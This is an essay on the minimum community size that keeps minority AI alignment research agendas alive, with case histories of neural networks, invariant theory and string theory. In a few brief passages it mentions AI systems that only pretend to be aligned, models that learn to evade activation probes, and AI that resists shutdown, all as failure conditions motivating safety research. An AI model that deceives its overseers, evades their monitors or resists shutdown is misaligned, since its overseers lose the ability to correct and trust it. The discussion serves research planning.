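# How many people an alignment research agenda needs to survive as a minority effort

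## What an alignment agenda needs in order to stay alive

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants, and place it within the broader field of AI safety. Other researchers define it differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current work looks only at whether a system behaves as intended, because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces many of these disagreements to different ideas about what kind of system needs aligning.

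A research agenda is a line of work with its own central problem, methods and open questions. Shallow Review's *Methodology*, which explains how an annual survey of technical AI safety sorts its material, counts about 70 agendas for the year to November 2025. The survey groups work into one agenda if the methods or aims are similar, or if the same leaders and collaborators recur. The boundaries are loose, and one person can appear under several agendas.

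This section uses two recurring examples, agent foundations and singular learning theory. Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is and how a very capable one could keep its goals while modifying itself. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn. Researchers who apply it to alignment, many of them at an organization called Timaeus, look for structures that form inside a neural network during training, in the hope of catching deception or a dangerous ability early. Both are minority agendas, meaning that most researchers and funders in the field do not pursue them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates agenda sizes ranging from three full-time equivalents (FTEs, one FTE being one person's full working time) for one mathematical theory of agents to more than 500 for adjusting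 models by optimizing their outputs.

### Why keep a minority agenda going, and why not

The main reason to keep a minority agenda alive is that the favoured approaches may fail, and may fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider a developer who stacks ten safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, so that disaster follows only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all the techniques fail under the same conditions. So the protection depends on how different the techniques are.

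Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques and seven conditions under which each might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that only pretends to be aligned. Three of the techniques fit easily into today's training methods. They rely on feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, or supervision by a weaker system, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. The two proposals with the fewest weaknesses were also the most expensive, which gives companies little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai add that holding some methods in reserve is useful. If AI systems turned out to resist being shut down, for instance, developers would want to already have a training method that makes resistance less likely.

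Their analysis is a set of reasoned judgments, which they call exploratory, and its seven techniques don't include agent foundations or singular learning theory. We can still only guess whether those two agendas would hold up where the favoured ones fail. There is better evidence that the favoured tools have gaps. FAR.AI (2026) reported in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that much of its July meeting of nearly 200 people dealt with tools that fall short, including probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) that a model learns to evade. A commenter replying to *PSA*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong about how few people work on aligning superintelligent AI, sees a real chance that today's methods will "break down during an intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

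The idea of spreading effort across different lines of research is fairly old in this field. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) proposed judging a line of research by whether it helps to cover reasonable assumptions about future AI, including those that other work neglects.

Philosophers of science have described older cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had seemingly rigorous demonstrations that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, chiefly Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that science was better off for it. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe a field that reached consensus too soon. An influential but flawed 1954 study convinced researchers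 that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The field settled on acid as the cause of peptic ulcers, and nearly thirty years passed before Warren and Marshall's 1983 work overturned that view.

People tell these stories because the neglected idea proved right, but Kitcher also describes one that proved wrong. Joseph Priestley and a handful of other chemists defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, into the 1790s. Kitcher thinks it wasn't bad for chemistry that they gave the theory every last chance, but by then very few people still worked on it, so their efforts took little away from other research.

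Some agendas deserve to end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its own support for agent foundations because, according to a reply under its June 2024 newsletter, its leaders did not have enough hope in it to continue. A commenter on *PSA* gives a more general reason for pessimism about alignment theory, arguing that theorists expected human-level AI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, but companies got there by trial and error with large amounts of computing power, leaving abstract theory with no obvious application. One person objected that some theoretical work is meant to apply directly to language models, and another that trial and error is a poor plan for a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone.

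Even a promising agenda may not deserve staff if people are scarce. Kitcher has a small model of this. *N* scientists can attack a problem by either of two methods, only one of which can work. With *n* people on it, a method succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To make success as likely as possible, the community should assign

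*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

people to the better method and the rest to the weaker one. The weaker method should get anyone at all only if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Take *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, values picked purely for illustration. A community of 100 should put about 32 people on the weaker method. A community of 30 should put nobody on it, and dividing the work starts to pay only at about 36 people.

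Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. The first few people add little to the chance of success, the next add much more, and the last add little again. On his formula for this case, a method with a tenth of the people it could usefully employ has less than 3 percent of the chance of success it would have with all of them. If alignment agendas work this way, a very small one contributes almost nothing to solving the problem now.

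However, the model leaves out the value of a reserve. It calculates the chance of success for one fixed division of labour, whereas a reserve lets people move later, when they know more. A handful of researchers may add almost nothing to the odds this year and still be worth their salaries if they make that move possible. But Wu and O'Connor point out that researchers lack the time, money and energy to explore several options indefinitely, and that whatever protects unpopular ideas also tends to slow agreement on good ones. They defend transient diversity, which should last long enough for a fair test and then end. A funder who accepts the case for a minority agenda therefore still needs some idea of what result would be a reason to stop funding it.

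### Continuity, succession and readiness for expansion

An agenda kept in reserve is of little use unless somebody can resume the work, and papers alone are not enough for that. Much research skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with experts and which nobody has fully written down. In alignment, some of what people could write down also stays unwritten. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who expect human-level AI soon and think they can't spare the time to write papers.

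The people who carry this knowledge have three jobs: continuity, succession and readiness for expansion. Continuity means that the agenda always has some active researchers who can do its work and judge it. Succession means that new researchers become able to lead the work and train others. Readiness for expansion means that the agenda can absorb many new people and a lot of new money within a year or two without losing quality. Succession and expansion both depend on mentors, researchers experienced enough in the agenda to train others to lead work in it.

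An agenda might have six researchers, two of whom founded it and are its only mentors. The other four can prove the theorems, run the experiments and spot a bad argument, and all six read each other's drafts. The agenda has continuity, and the group might go on this way for ten years. But its students leave for better-paid jobs before they have led a project, and the four have always worked on problems that the founders picked, so none of them has learned how to pick one. Succession has failed, though an outsider couldn't tell that from the group's steady output of papers.

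If the favoured approach runs into trouble, a funder may offer to pay for forty new people within a year. With two mentors who can each train two newcomers at a time, the agenda has room for four. The other thirty-six could read everything the group has published and still spend their first year on ideas the founders tried long ago and dropped without writing up.

Some rough arithmetic helps here. Suppose each of the six has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them. Suppose also that all six work for one employer, and that there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that the employer drops the agenda. These rates are as invented as the agenda. Taking each risk separately:

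| Event | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All six researchers leave, one by one | 0.5% | 25% |
| Both mentors leave | 17% | 63% |
| The employer drops the agenda | 23% | 54% |

Over five years, the group is very unlikely to lose all its members through separate departures. It is far more likely to lose both people who could train a successor, and even more likely to lose its employer. An agenda is a single-organization agenda if nearly all its active researchers work for one employer. That employer's decision to drop the agenda is a common shock, meaning an event that hits all of an agenda's institutions at once. The exit of a shared funder is another. Hiring a seventh or even a tenth researcher does not reduce the risk of losing the employer (the last row of the table). If a second employer has the same yearly risk and decides independently, the five-year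 chance of losing every employer falls to about 5 percent. If both employers depend on the same grant, much of that reduction disappears.

### Why "how few?" has no single answer

Six people are plenty on one reading of the table and far too few on another. Conservation biologists have had the same difficulty with endangered species. They define a minimum viable population as the smallest one with a given chance of persisting for a given time. Mark Shaffer's 1981 definition required a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and he said he had chosen both figures "tentatively and arbitrarily". According to *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011), later practice settled on a 5 percent risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years.

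Some biologists nonetheless proposed a universal minimum of about 5,000 adults. Flather and colleagues reexamined the data behind the proposal and found no support for it. For one set of 102 species, the plausible minimums ran from 425 individuals to 54,712, and for about 60 percent of the species the uncertainty range excluded 5,000. There is no reason to expect the minimum to vary less among research communities than among species. Flather and colleagues also note that a population's size matters little to its risk of extinction when it is declining fast and steadily. An agenda whose funder is withdrawing is in much the same position as a species losing its habitat.

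The matching idea for research is a minimum viable community, the smallest set of people, institutions and funders that gives an agenda an acceptable chance of surviving a stated number of years. Estimating its size requires choosing both the number of years and the acceptable chance of loss. A century suits a species, but someone who wants a reserve in case current alignment methods fail may care about five years or fifteen. Data can't settle the acceptable chance of loss, because that depends on how much the agenda would be worth if people came to need it.

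The remaining choice is what counts as alive. On the weakest standard, an agenda is alive as long as people can find and read its papers, which requires no researchers. A stricter standard requires people who can do the work, and a still stricter one requires a group that can grow. Published output is a poor guide to whether an agenda meets either of the stricter standards, because some agendas are active without publishing. Shallow Review lists agendas and organizations that are active but produced nothing public during the year, separately from a "Graveyard" of those known to be inactive.

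Most of the evidence on minimum size comes from work done for other purposes. Historians have described how neural network research survived its unpopular years and how other small fields survived or died, though they are less likely to have written about fields that vanished early. Statistics on research groups mostly measure papers and citations, which are weak evidence of whether a skill outlasts the person who has it. The models of small populations come largely from biology and the philosophy of science. The evidence on alignment itself consists of headcounts, announcements by organizations that opened or closed teams, and records of training programmes. Arb Research compiled its headcounts to help newcomers navigate the field and spent about two hours on each entry, so a range such as "10 to 50" is an informed guess. Tests of AI research agents measure whether a machine can complete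 a research task. They help show whether machines could do an agenda's work, but are much weaker evidence of whether machines could teach it.

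## How many people kept neural network research going

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections when it gives a wrong answer. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but for decades most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for the computer to reason with. Neural networks fell out of favour twice, from about 1969 to 1986 and again from about 1995 to 2007. Their later dominance of AI makes them the best-known case of a minority line of research that survived and then grew rapidly.

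Estimates of how many people kept neural network research going in the early 1970s range from a dozen names to a few hundred researchers, although the usual account credits a stubborn handful. For the second period, one witness remembered five laboratories, but by then neural networks already had more influence in the scientific literature than symbolic AI. These figures measure different things, and most are weak evidence of how few people would have been enough.

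### Who left and who stayed after 1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that a network with one layer of adjustable connections can't compute some simple functions. They also guessed that adding layers would not lead to progress. In popular accounts, the book ended the field.

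Olazaran (1991) interviewed people who had been there for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that much of the field had already gone. There were two large American groups besides Rosenblatt's. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford ran into trouble with its network machines in the mid-1960s and turned to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning method worked well. The other, at the Stanford Research Institute, stopped when the money for its machine ran out in 1966 and took up robotics as part of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, in the last years before he died in a boating accident in 1971.

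By then Rosenblatt had little money left. A Cornell colleague recalled that grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". His main, and perhaps only, funder was the US Office of Naval Research, which made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s, according to a former official there. The military research agency ARPA could fund projects costing millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that three symbolic AI groups, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, received 75 percent of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974. American neural network research had relied on a few military funders, and their loss of interest was a common shock of the kind described in the previous section.

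Most of the people who continued neural network research through the 1970s had different employers and different reasons for doing it. Olazaran names twelve and says the list is incomplete. Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander worked in Europe. Michael Arbib, Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper worked in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan.

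Much of their work was about brains and memory. Willshaw and von der Malsburg modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into orderly maps, while Anderson and Kohonen studied memories that can be recalled from a fragment of their content. This work was neuroscience or psychology, so it didn't depend on the perceptron's reputation. It also had some official standing in Britain. Sir James Lighthill's 1973 report to the country's research council is notorious for leading to cuts in AI funding, but it gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

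Some researchers also trained successors, though very little of this is on record. Willshaw and Hinton, two of Olazaran's twelve names, had the same supervisor, H. C. Longuet-Higgins. Other researchers left the field, including David Marr, who published neural models of the brain between 1969 and 1971, then became convinced that the approach lacked something important and moved to machine vision in the symbolic tradition.

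*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) gives a much larger estimate for the early 1970s, "perhaps no more than a few hundred researchers worldwide". The paper doesn't explain this figure, so it is a rough guess, but it doesn't contradict Olazaran. His dozen are people whose work still looked important in 1991. The few hundred would include their students and collaborators, and many people who appear in no history of the field. The twelve may have needed these others to referee their papers, hire their students and argue with them, so we can't conclude that twelve people were enough.

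Rappa and Debackere also surveyed the field in 1990 and received 720 replies. They called the earliest quarter of respondents to enter the field, roughly those who began before 1984, pioneers. Among respondents at universities, nearly 70 percent of the pioneers had started as students, compared with about 54 percent of those who came later. The pioneers cared less about funding and about what leading researchers thought. They intended to stay for more than ten years, while later arrivals, whether students or graduates, planned to stay for two to five.

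The survey can't show how many students gave up, so it is only limited evidence that students make good recruits for an unpopular field. Rappa and Debackere found their respondents through papers from 1988 and 1989, so anyone who quit in 1975 is missing. They also point out that pioneers who started later in life were more likely to have retired by 1990, which alone would raise the share of respondents who had started as students.

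### From a small meeting to a crowded field

For most of the 1970s, the remaining neural network researchers hardly formed a community. In June 1979 Hinton and Anderson organized a small meeting in La Jolla, California. Anderson later told Olazaran that they did so because people were doing similar work without communicating with each other. David Rumelhart, a psychologist who became a leader of the revival, also remembered these researchers as isolated and not very visible. There were still people who could do the work, but it is less clear whether enough of them could judge each other's work.

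In 1981 a group formed at the University of California, San Diego, to study what its members called parallel distributed processing, or PDP. It had sixteen members by 1986, when it published two influential volumes. From 1981 to 1984, some of them also met about once a year with a few outsiders, including the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who described the meetings as a "small kind of revolutionary cell".

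Several of the sixteen, including Rumelhart, James McClelland and Donald Norman, were converts from the symbolic tradition. Rumelhart had taught courses on *Perceptrons* and on Minsky's book about symbolic methods, and had followed the symbolic one in his own research. Such people switched out of frustration. Norman, for example, wanted a model of the mind that could cope with missing information and errors, as people do, and symbolic programs had trouble with that. A count of the survivors in 1979 would have missed these converts, who were established scientists and already knew how to run a research programme. The revival drew on them as well as on successors the survivors had trained.

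The group's most important technical result was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. It measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. This gave researchers a practical way to train networks with several layers, which Minsky and Papert had doubted anyone would find. One early demonstration, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. After training on 1,024 words, it was 95 percent accurate on those words and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. It impressed people partly because its developers had built it in a summer, although a commercial program based on hand-written rules still performed better.

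Olazaran's attendance and membership figures show how quickly people arrived.

| Year | Meeting or organization | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Santa Barbara meeting | 60 |
| 1986 | Snowbird meeting, Utah | 160 |
| 1987 | First International Conference on Neural Networks, San Diego | 1,500 |
| 1988 | Second conference in the same series | 2,200 |
| 1989 | International Neural Network Society | 3,500 members |

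Audiences include people who are merely curious, so these figures are upper bounds on the number of working researchers. According to Olazaran, Rappa and Debackere (1989) used 2,740 paper abstracts in *The emergence of a new technology* to trace the field's growth from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. He also reports a growth rate of 60 percent for those years, which is too slow for a sixfold rise, so the dates or the totals must be approximate, though the order of magnitude is believable. For their later survey, Rappa and Debackere found more than 3,000 people who had published on neural networks in 1988 and 1989.

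A field with perhaps a few hundred people absorbed thousands within about three years. There were far too few mentors for the newcomers to have learned through apprenticeship. But backpropagation worked on many kinds of network, and a newcomer with a computer could try it on a problem from their own discipline, as many physicists did.

Quality may have suffered. Widrow, who went to the Snowbird meeting in 1986 after two decades away from the field, remembered that some of the talks made sense, some didn't, and nobody was very critical. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, Widrow had to raise a hand and introduce himself, because nobody in the room had recognized him. His papers had stayed in circulation, but the new field had lost touch with a person who could have explained them. In 1988 he was directing a study of neural networks for the US military.

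That study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (formerly ARPA), approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director for research called the programme a gamble and admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support the belief that large networks would do well on large problems.

### Five laboratories, and thousands of papers

The belief turned out to be correct, but showing this took more than twenty years. In the 1990s a rival method called the support-vector machine became popular. It sorts examples into classes by finding the best dividing boundary between them, and it worked very well on the small datasets of the time. Training one is also a convex problem, which guarantees that any solution that can't be improved by small steps is the best one overall. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so it can settle on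 a poor solution, and many researchers considered this disqualifying.

Cardon and colleagues describe the years from 1995 to 2007 as a second winter for neural networks, when institutions rarely supported the work and conferences rejected the papers. The people who persisted gathered around Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun had built a network at AT&T's Bell Labs that read handwritten postcodes, and Bengio ran a laboratory. In 2018, a computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that in those years "there were five laboratories in the world that knew how" to make these networks work, and that the researcher's own was not one of them.

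This is the closest anyone has come to recording a minimum for the period, but the evidence is weak. It is one anonymous person's memory from a decade or more later. The published interview doesn't name the five laboratories, and there is no count of the people in them. At five to ten people each, the total would have been 25 to 50, but five to ten is only a guess at the size of a typical laboratory.

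The publication record looks quite different. Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI from Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers. They measured influence by comparing how many publications each collection cited for different periods. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Neural networks overtook it in the mid-1990s, as the neural network winter was beginning.

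Part of the explanation is that the search covered terms such as "artificial neural network" and "perceptron" across the sciences, so it would include an engineer who used a small standard network to predict when a pump would fail. Many people could do that by the 1990s, but very few could train a network with many layers, which is what "deep" means in deep learning. The vision researcher was talking about this second skill, which most of the work found by the search didn't require.

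The ratio has other limitations. It compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which was collapsing in the early 1990s, so neural network research could pull ahead without growing. It also leaves out support-vector machines, which were crowding out neural networks. The collections run up to February 2018, so citations from papers written after the deep learning boom began could make the field look stronger in the 1990s than it seemed at the time.

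The skill was rare because so much of it was tacit. Designing a deep network meant choosing the number of layers, the number of units in each, how to connect them, what values to start from and how long to train. Researchers had little theory to guide them, so they used trial and error to find combinations that worked. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that the papers of Hinton's circle were frightening to read, because they described enormously complicated systems in a few lines, without the equations needed to understand them. The pioneer called the work a hacker's job. A laboratory could have all the papers and still fail, as the vision researcher's did.

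Neural networks as a whole were therefore never close to disappearing in this period. Banks were using LeCun's kind of network to check the amounts on cheques, and students could learn the basics in many places. The skill that could have died out was much narrower, and the people who had it could recruit from the many ordinary users of neural networks. An alignment agenda with five research groups would be in a weaker position if it had no similar pool of people to recruit from.

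### CIFAR, and the students who stayed

The deep learning group's best-known patron was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for long-running programmes that connect researchers at different universities. Hinton had joined its first programme in 1987, after moving to Toronto. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), a history written for CIFAR, names eleven early members: Hinton, Bengio, Fleet, LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling, Sebastian Seung, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas.

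Cardon and colleagues overstate CIFAR's role when they write that it was the group's only source of support. By their own dates, the winter had lasted nine years before the programme began, and Sandusky mentions that Hinton's earlier work in Canada also had money from the national science funding council. Sandusky doesn't give the programme's budget or say how often its members met, so there is no reliable figure here for the cost of holding such a group together. CIFAR also has an obvious interest in presenting its role favourably.

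The programme's most measurable product was a summer school, which in 2005 brought 28 competitively chosen participants to Toronto for an intensive week. It copied the design of a school Hinton had run in San Diego during the first revival. A week is far too short to train somebody to lead research, but it could bring a fair share of the world's interested students together with most of the people who knew how to train deep networks. That must have been very valuable to students in departments where nobody else worked on the subject.

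Keeping students in the field was hard. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, a collection of interview excerpts, quotes Bengio as saying that in the late 1990s and early 2000s "I had to twist my students' arms" to make them work on neural networks. They were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers because of the topic, and reviewers often did. Bengio tried to reassure them by showing mathematically why the popular methods would fail on more ambitious problems, which gave them a technical argument for their work.

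The group also created its own places to present work. Cardon and colleagues recount that when the field's main machine learning conference, NIPS, turned down its papers in 2007, the group organized a separate meeting and drove participants to a hotel in Vancouver. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" The meeting also gave these researchers company. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered that when LeCun visited the researcher's lab, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

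No source gives the number of students who started on deep networks between 1995 and 2007 or the number who switched to something safer, so we can't calculate a retention rate. The anecdotes come from people who stayed, or who came back when the field was famous. They still show that supervisors had to put effort into persuasion, and that students worried more about jobs and publications than about the difficulty of the work.

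### The rush after 2012

In October 2012 Hinton's team presented a deep network at a computer vision conference, after entering it in a contest to label photographs. According to the vision researcher's account in Cardon and colleagues, the three best conventional entries had error rates between 27 and 28 percent, while the network's was 17 percent. Li Fei-Fei, whose group had built the image collection, asked LeCun whether the new models were different from the ones he had worked on in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same.

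Researchers in speech, text and translation adopted deep networks one field after another, some starting before 2012. No count of people for this second expansion is as good as the one for 1986 to 1988, but the summer school's enrollment gives a rough indication. Sandusky reports that the school had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024, or about 135 a year if it ran every year. That average is nearly five times the size of the first class, and the later classes must have been much larger still, since the early ones were small. But the organizers could admit only as many students as they could pay for and teach, and the field grew far beyond the school.

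A few laboratories had a skill that others had failed to learn from their papers, but they largely didn't have to pass it on. Cardon and colleagues stress that open, easy-to-use software brought in data scientists and programmers who had never belonged to AI's small circle. Once somebody had shared the code for a working design, a newcomer could run it, change one part and see what happened. People still needed judgment to do original work, but they could acquire it by practice, using tests that showed within days whether they had improved anything.

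Singular learning theory might expand in a similar way, to the extent that its methods become programs that people can run on real networks. Agent foundations seems less likely to, because its results are definitions and proofs, and a beginner can't run a benchmark to find out that a new definition of an agent is wrong. The number of mentors limits the growth of an agenda like that much more than it limited the growth of deep learning. A later section covers how quickly mentors can train people.

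### Would neural networks have come back anyway?

Some researchers reject the idea that so few people kept the field going. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland worked on neural networks through the second lean period, has long argued that the popular history leaves out earlier and parallel work. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a design that lets a network hold on to information over many steps. Cardon and colleagues list this design among the period's inventions, but tell the story of the winter mainly through Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Historians who work backwards from three famous people will tend to find the people around them. Cardon and colleagues also rely heavily, for their account of the winter, on interviews with French researchers who took part in the revival, and other witnesses might have named other laboratories.

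If Schmidhuber is right, more people had the skill than is usually thought, and the minimum needed to keep the research going may have been higher than five laboratories. It may also have been lower, since one group might have been enough if the others had closed. We can't tell which from the history, because all the groups survived.

Backpropagation would probably have been found again even if its original community had disappeared, because several people found it independently. Seppo Linnainmaa formulated the method in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985, all before the famous paper of 1986. Minsky and Papert may have helped without meaning to. Their book, the most famous attack on neural networks, called it an important research problem to find out whether networks with more layers could learn. Olazaran argues that their remarks made this the field's obvious challenge.

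Still, sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's version of backpropagation and the 1986 paper, which was the first version to revive the field. That paper came from a group that had spent five years preparing examples, arguments and an audience. A community may not be needed to come up with an idea, but it may make a large difference to how soon people use it.

Hardware and data probably explain more of the revival than the persistence of any group does. Olazaran quotes an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski, a PDP member, that the cost of computing had been falling about tenfold every five years. At that rate, computing was roughly 2,500 times cheaper in 1986 than in 1969. The official who had funded Rosenblatt's early work doubted that more money would have helped, because the machines Rosenblatt needed didn't exist. For the second revival, Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 result in which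 graphics chips trained a network up to 70 times faster than before. The 2012 contest used 1.2 million labelled images, about 130 times as many as LeCun's 1989 postcode collection.

Deep Dojo quotes LeCun as saying that large datasets and fast computers made many of the group's clever techniques from the lean years "moot". Hinton likewise credits better hardware and more data, together with "a slight improvement in the techniques". Both had strong reasons to say the opposite. If they are right, much of what the small community discovered in those years turned out to be unnecessary.

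The researchers who kept working on neural networks were ready when the chips and the images arrived. Hinton had students who could make several graphics processors work together on a large network, and who believed it was worth trying. Without them, somebody would probably have tried LeCun's 1980s design on a modern computer sooner or later. The community saved some years, but there is no good way to tell whether it was two or fifteen. A delay of that length would set back AI products, but in alignment it could determine whether a method is ready before a dangerous system is.

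Alignment agendas may not get the same help from outside. Cheaper computing revived neural networks because their main problem was a lack of computing power. If agent foundations is stuck because it lacks the right concepts, faster chips won't solve that, although AI systems that can do mathematics might. An agenda that has to solve its own central problem needs enough people to make progress on it, and the history of neural networks provides little evidence of how many that is.

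People study this case because it succeeded, and its two lean periods aren't independent successes, since Hinton was active in both. He is on the list for the 1970s, co-organized the La Jolla meeting, belonged to the PDP group and led the CIFAR programme. If he had left research in 1978, both periods might have gone differently, and no one could have predicted that from the head counts.

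## Other small research communities that survived or died out

People remember the lean years of neural networks because the field came back. There are also records of a branch of algebra that lost nearly all its researchers, a theory in physics that a few people kept working on for ten years, and a medical treatment that two institutes kept using after most Western doctors had dropped it. The smallest of these communities recovered fastest, so head count alone probably doesn't explain which ones survive.

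### Invariant theory, which lacked successors

Invariant theory is the study of what stays fixed in an algebraic expression when its variables change. Take *ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*² and replace *x* with 2*x*. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* become 4*a*, 2*b* and *c*, so the quantity *b*² − *ac* becomes 4(*b*² − *ac*). Any linear change of variables multiplies this quantity by a number that depends only on the change, so mathematicians call it an invariant. George Boole published the first work on such quantities in 1841, according to Encyclopaedia Italiana's *Invariant Theory* (2003). Arthur Cayley then posed the field's main problem, which was to find, for any given expression, a smallest set of invariants from which all the others could be built.

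Paul Gordan, for many years the leading authority on invariant theory, proved in 1868 that for expressions in two variables, a finite set of invariants is always enough to generate all the others. David Hilbert extended the result to any number of variables in 1888–1890. In 1893 Hilbert said he had completed the field's major tasks, and he left it. Many people have said invariant theory died around then.

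Charles Fisher wrote two papers in the 1960s about the death of invariant theory, which he attributed to the invariant theorists' failure to produce a next generation. In *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), he remarks that scientists usually think ideas attract attention through their intrinsic merit, and notice the need for an audience and successors only when a specialty is rising, declining or under attack. He also points out that a field can survive the loss of its central goal. Kurt Gödel proved that Hilbert's main aim in mathematical logic was unattainable, but Hilbert and others kept working on logic because it had plenty of other questions.

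Gordan's case fits the explanation well. A biography on the University of St Andrews website credits him with a single doctoral student, Emmy Noether. She continued his work for a while without pay, because German universities did not give posts to women. Gordan retired in 1910, and his chair went to Ernst Fischer, who also worked on invariants. The University of Evansville's *Ernst Sigismund Fischer (1875-1954)* quotes Hermann Weyl's view that Noether moved from Gordan's methods to Hilbert's under Fischer. She became one of the founders of modern algebra. Gordan's approach thus lost its only trained successor, even though the next professor in his chair worked on the same subject.

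Fisher's notes give biographical sources for about twenty named mathematicians in Britain, Germany and the United States. Far fewer than twenty were active at once, because these mathematicians span several generations. But the count leaves out the students Fisher traced as groups and everyone too minor for a biography.

Not everyone accepts that invariant theory died. In a scathing review of Fisher's first paper, *The death of a mathematical theory*, the reviewer complains that Fisher never compared it with other mathematical theories, so a reader can't tell whether its fate was unusual. The reviewer argues that other disciplines absorbed essential parts of the theory. The part mathematicians forgot was the symbolic method, a shorthand that let Gordan's school calculate invariants without writing everything out, and the reviewer thinks this method would have died anyway because its use was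 so narrow. According to the Encyclopaedia Italiana article, the number of researchers fell considerably but never reached zero. As late as 1923, Eduard Study published a textbook in which he openly opposed Hilbert's approach.

The symbolic method also came back when Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota gave it a modern foundation in 1984, about ninety years after Hilbert left the field. Publications alone made this recovery possible, but nobody urgently needed the method in the meantime.

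It is also hard to tell why invariant theory lacked successors. Students may have stayed away because there was nowhere to work, or because Hilbert had already solved the field's central problem. Fisher's comparison with logic shows that a field can outlive its main goal, but logic had many other open questions, and invariant theory may have had fewer that anybody cared about.

### String theory between 1974 and 1984

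String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings. It began in 1968 as an account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In an interview for the archives of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Schwarz (2000) estimated that a couple of hundred people worldwide were working on it at the peak, in 1971 or 1972. Almost all of them had stopped by 1974, because the equations required 10 or 26 dimensions and predicted massless particles that the strong force doesn't have, while a rival theory, quantum chromodynamics, explained the force convincingly. Schwarz (2012) writes in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry* that "only a few diehards continued".

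John Schwarz was one of the diehards. In 1974 he and Joël Scherk realized that one of the unwanted particles had the properties of the graviton, the particle that should carry gravity. They proposed string theory as a single theory of gravity and all the other forces, applying the same mathematics to a much larger problem. Tamiaki Yoneya had independently found the connection with gravity in Japan.

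Very few people took the idea up. Schwarz (2007), in *The Early Years of String Theory*, counts about 20 citations of the 1974 paper over the next decade, excluding those by its two authors. The committed community was two or three people at any one time, at two or three institutions: Scherk in Paris, Schwarz at Caltech and, from 1979, Michael Green in London. Schwarz's accounts mention about ten others who published something on strings in those years, including Yoneya, Lars Brink and David Olive.

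The effort nearly shrank to one person. Scherk had health problems and could work only about half-time by 1978–79, and he died in 1980. Green joined because he and Schwarz happened to start talking in the cafeteria at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in the summer of 1979.

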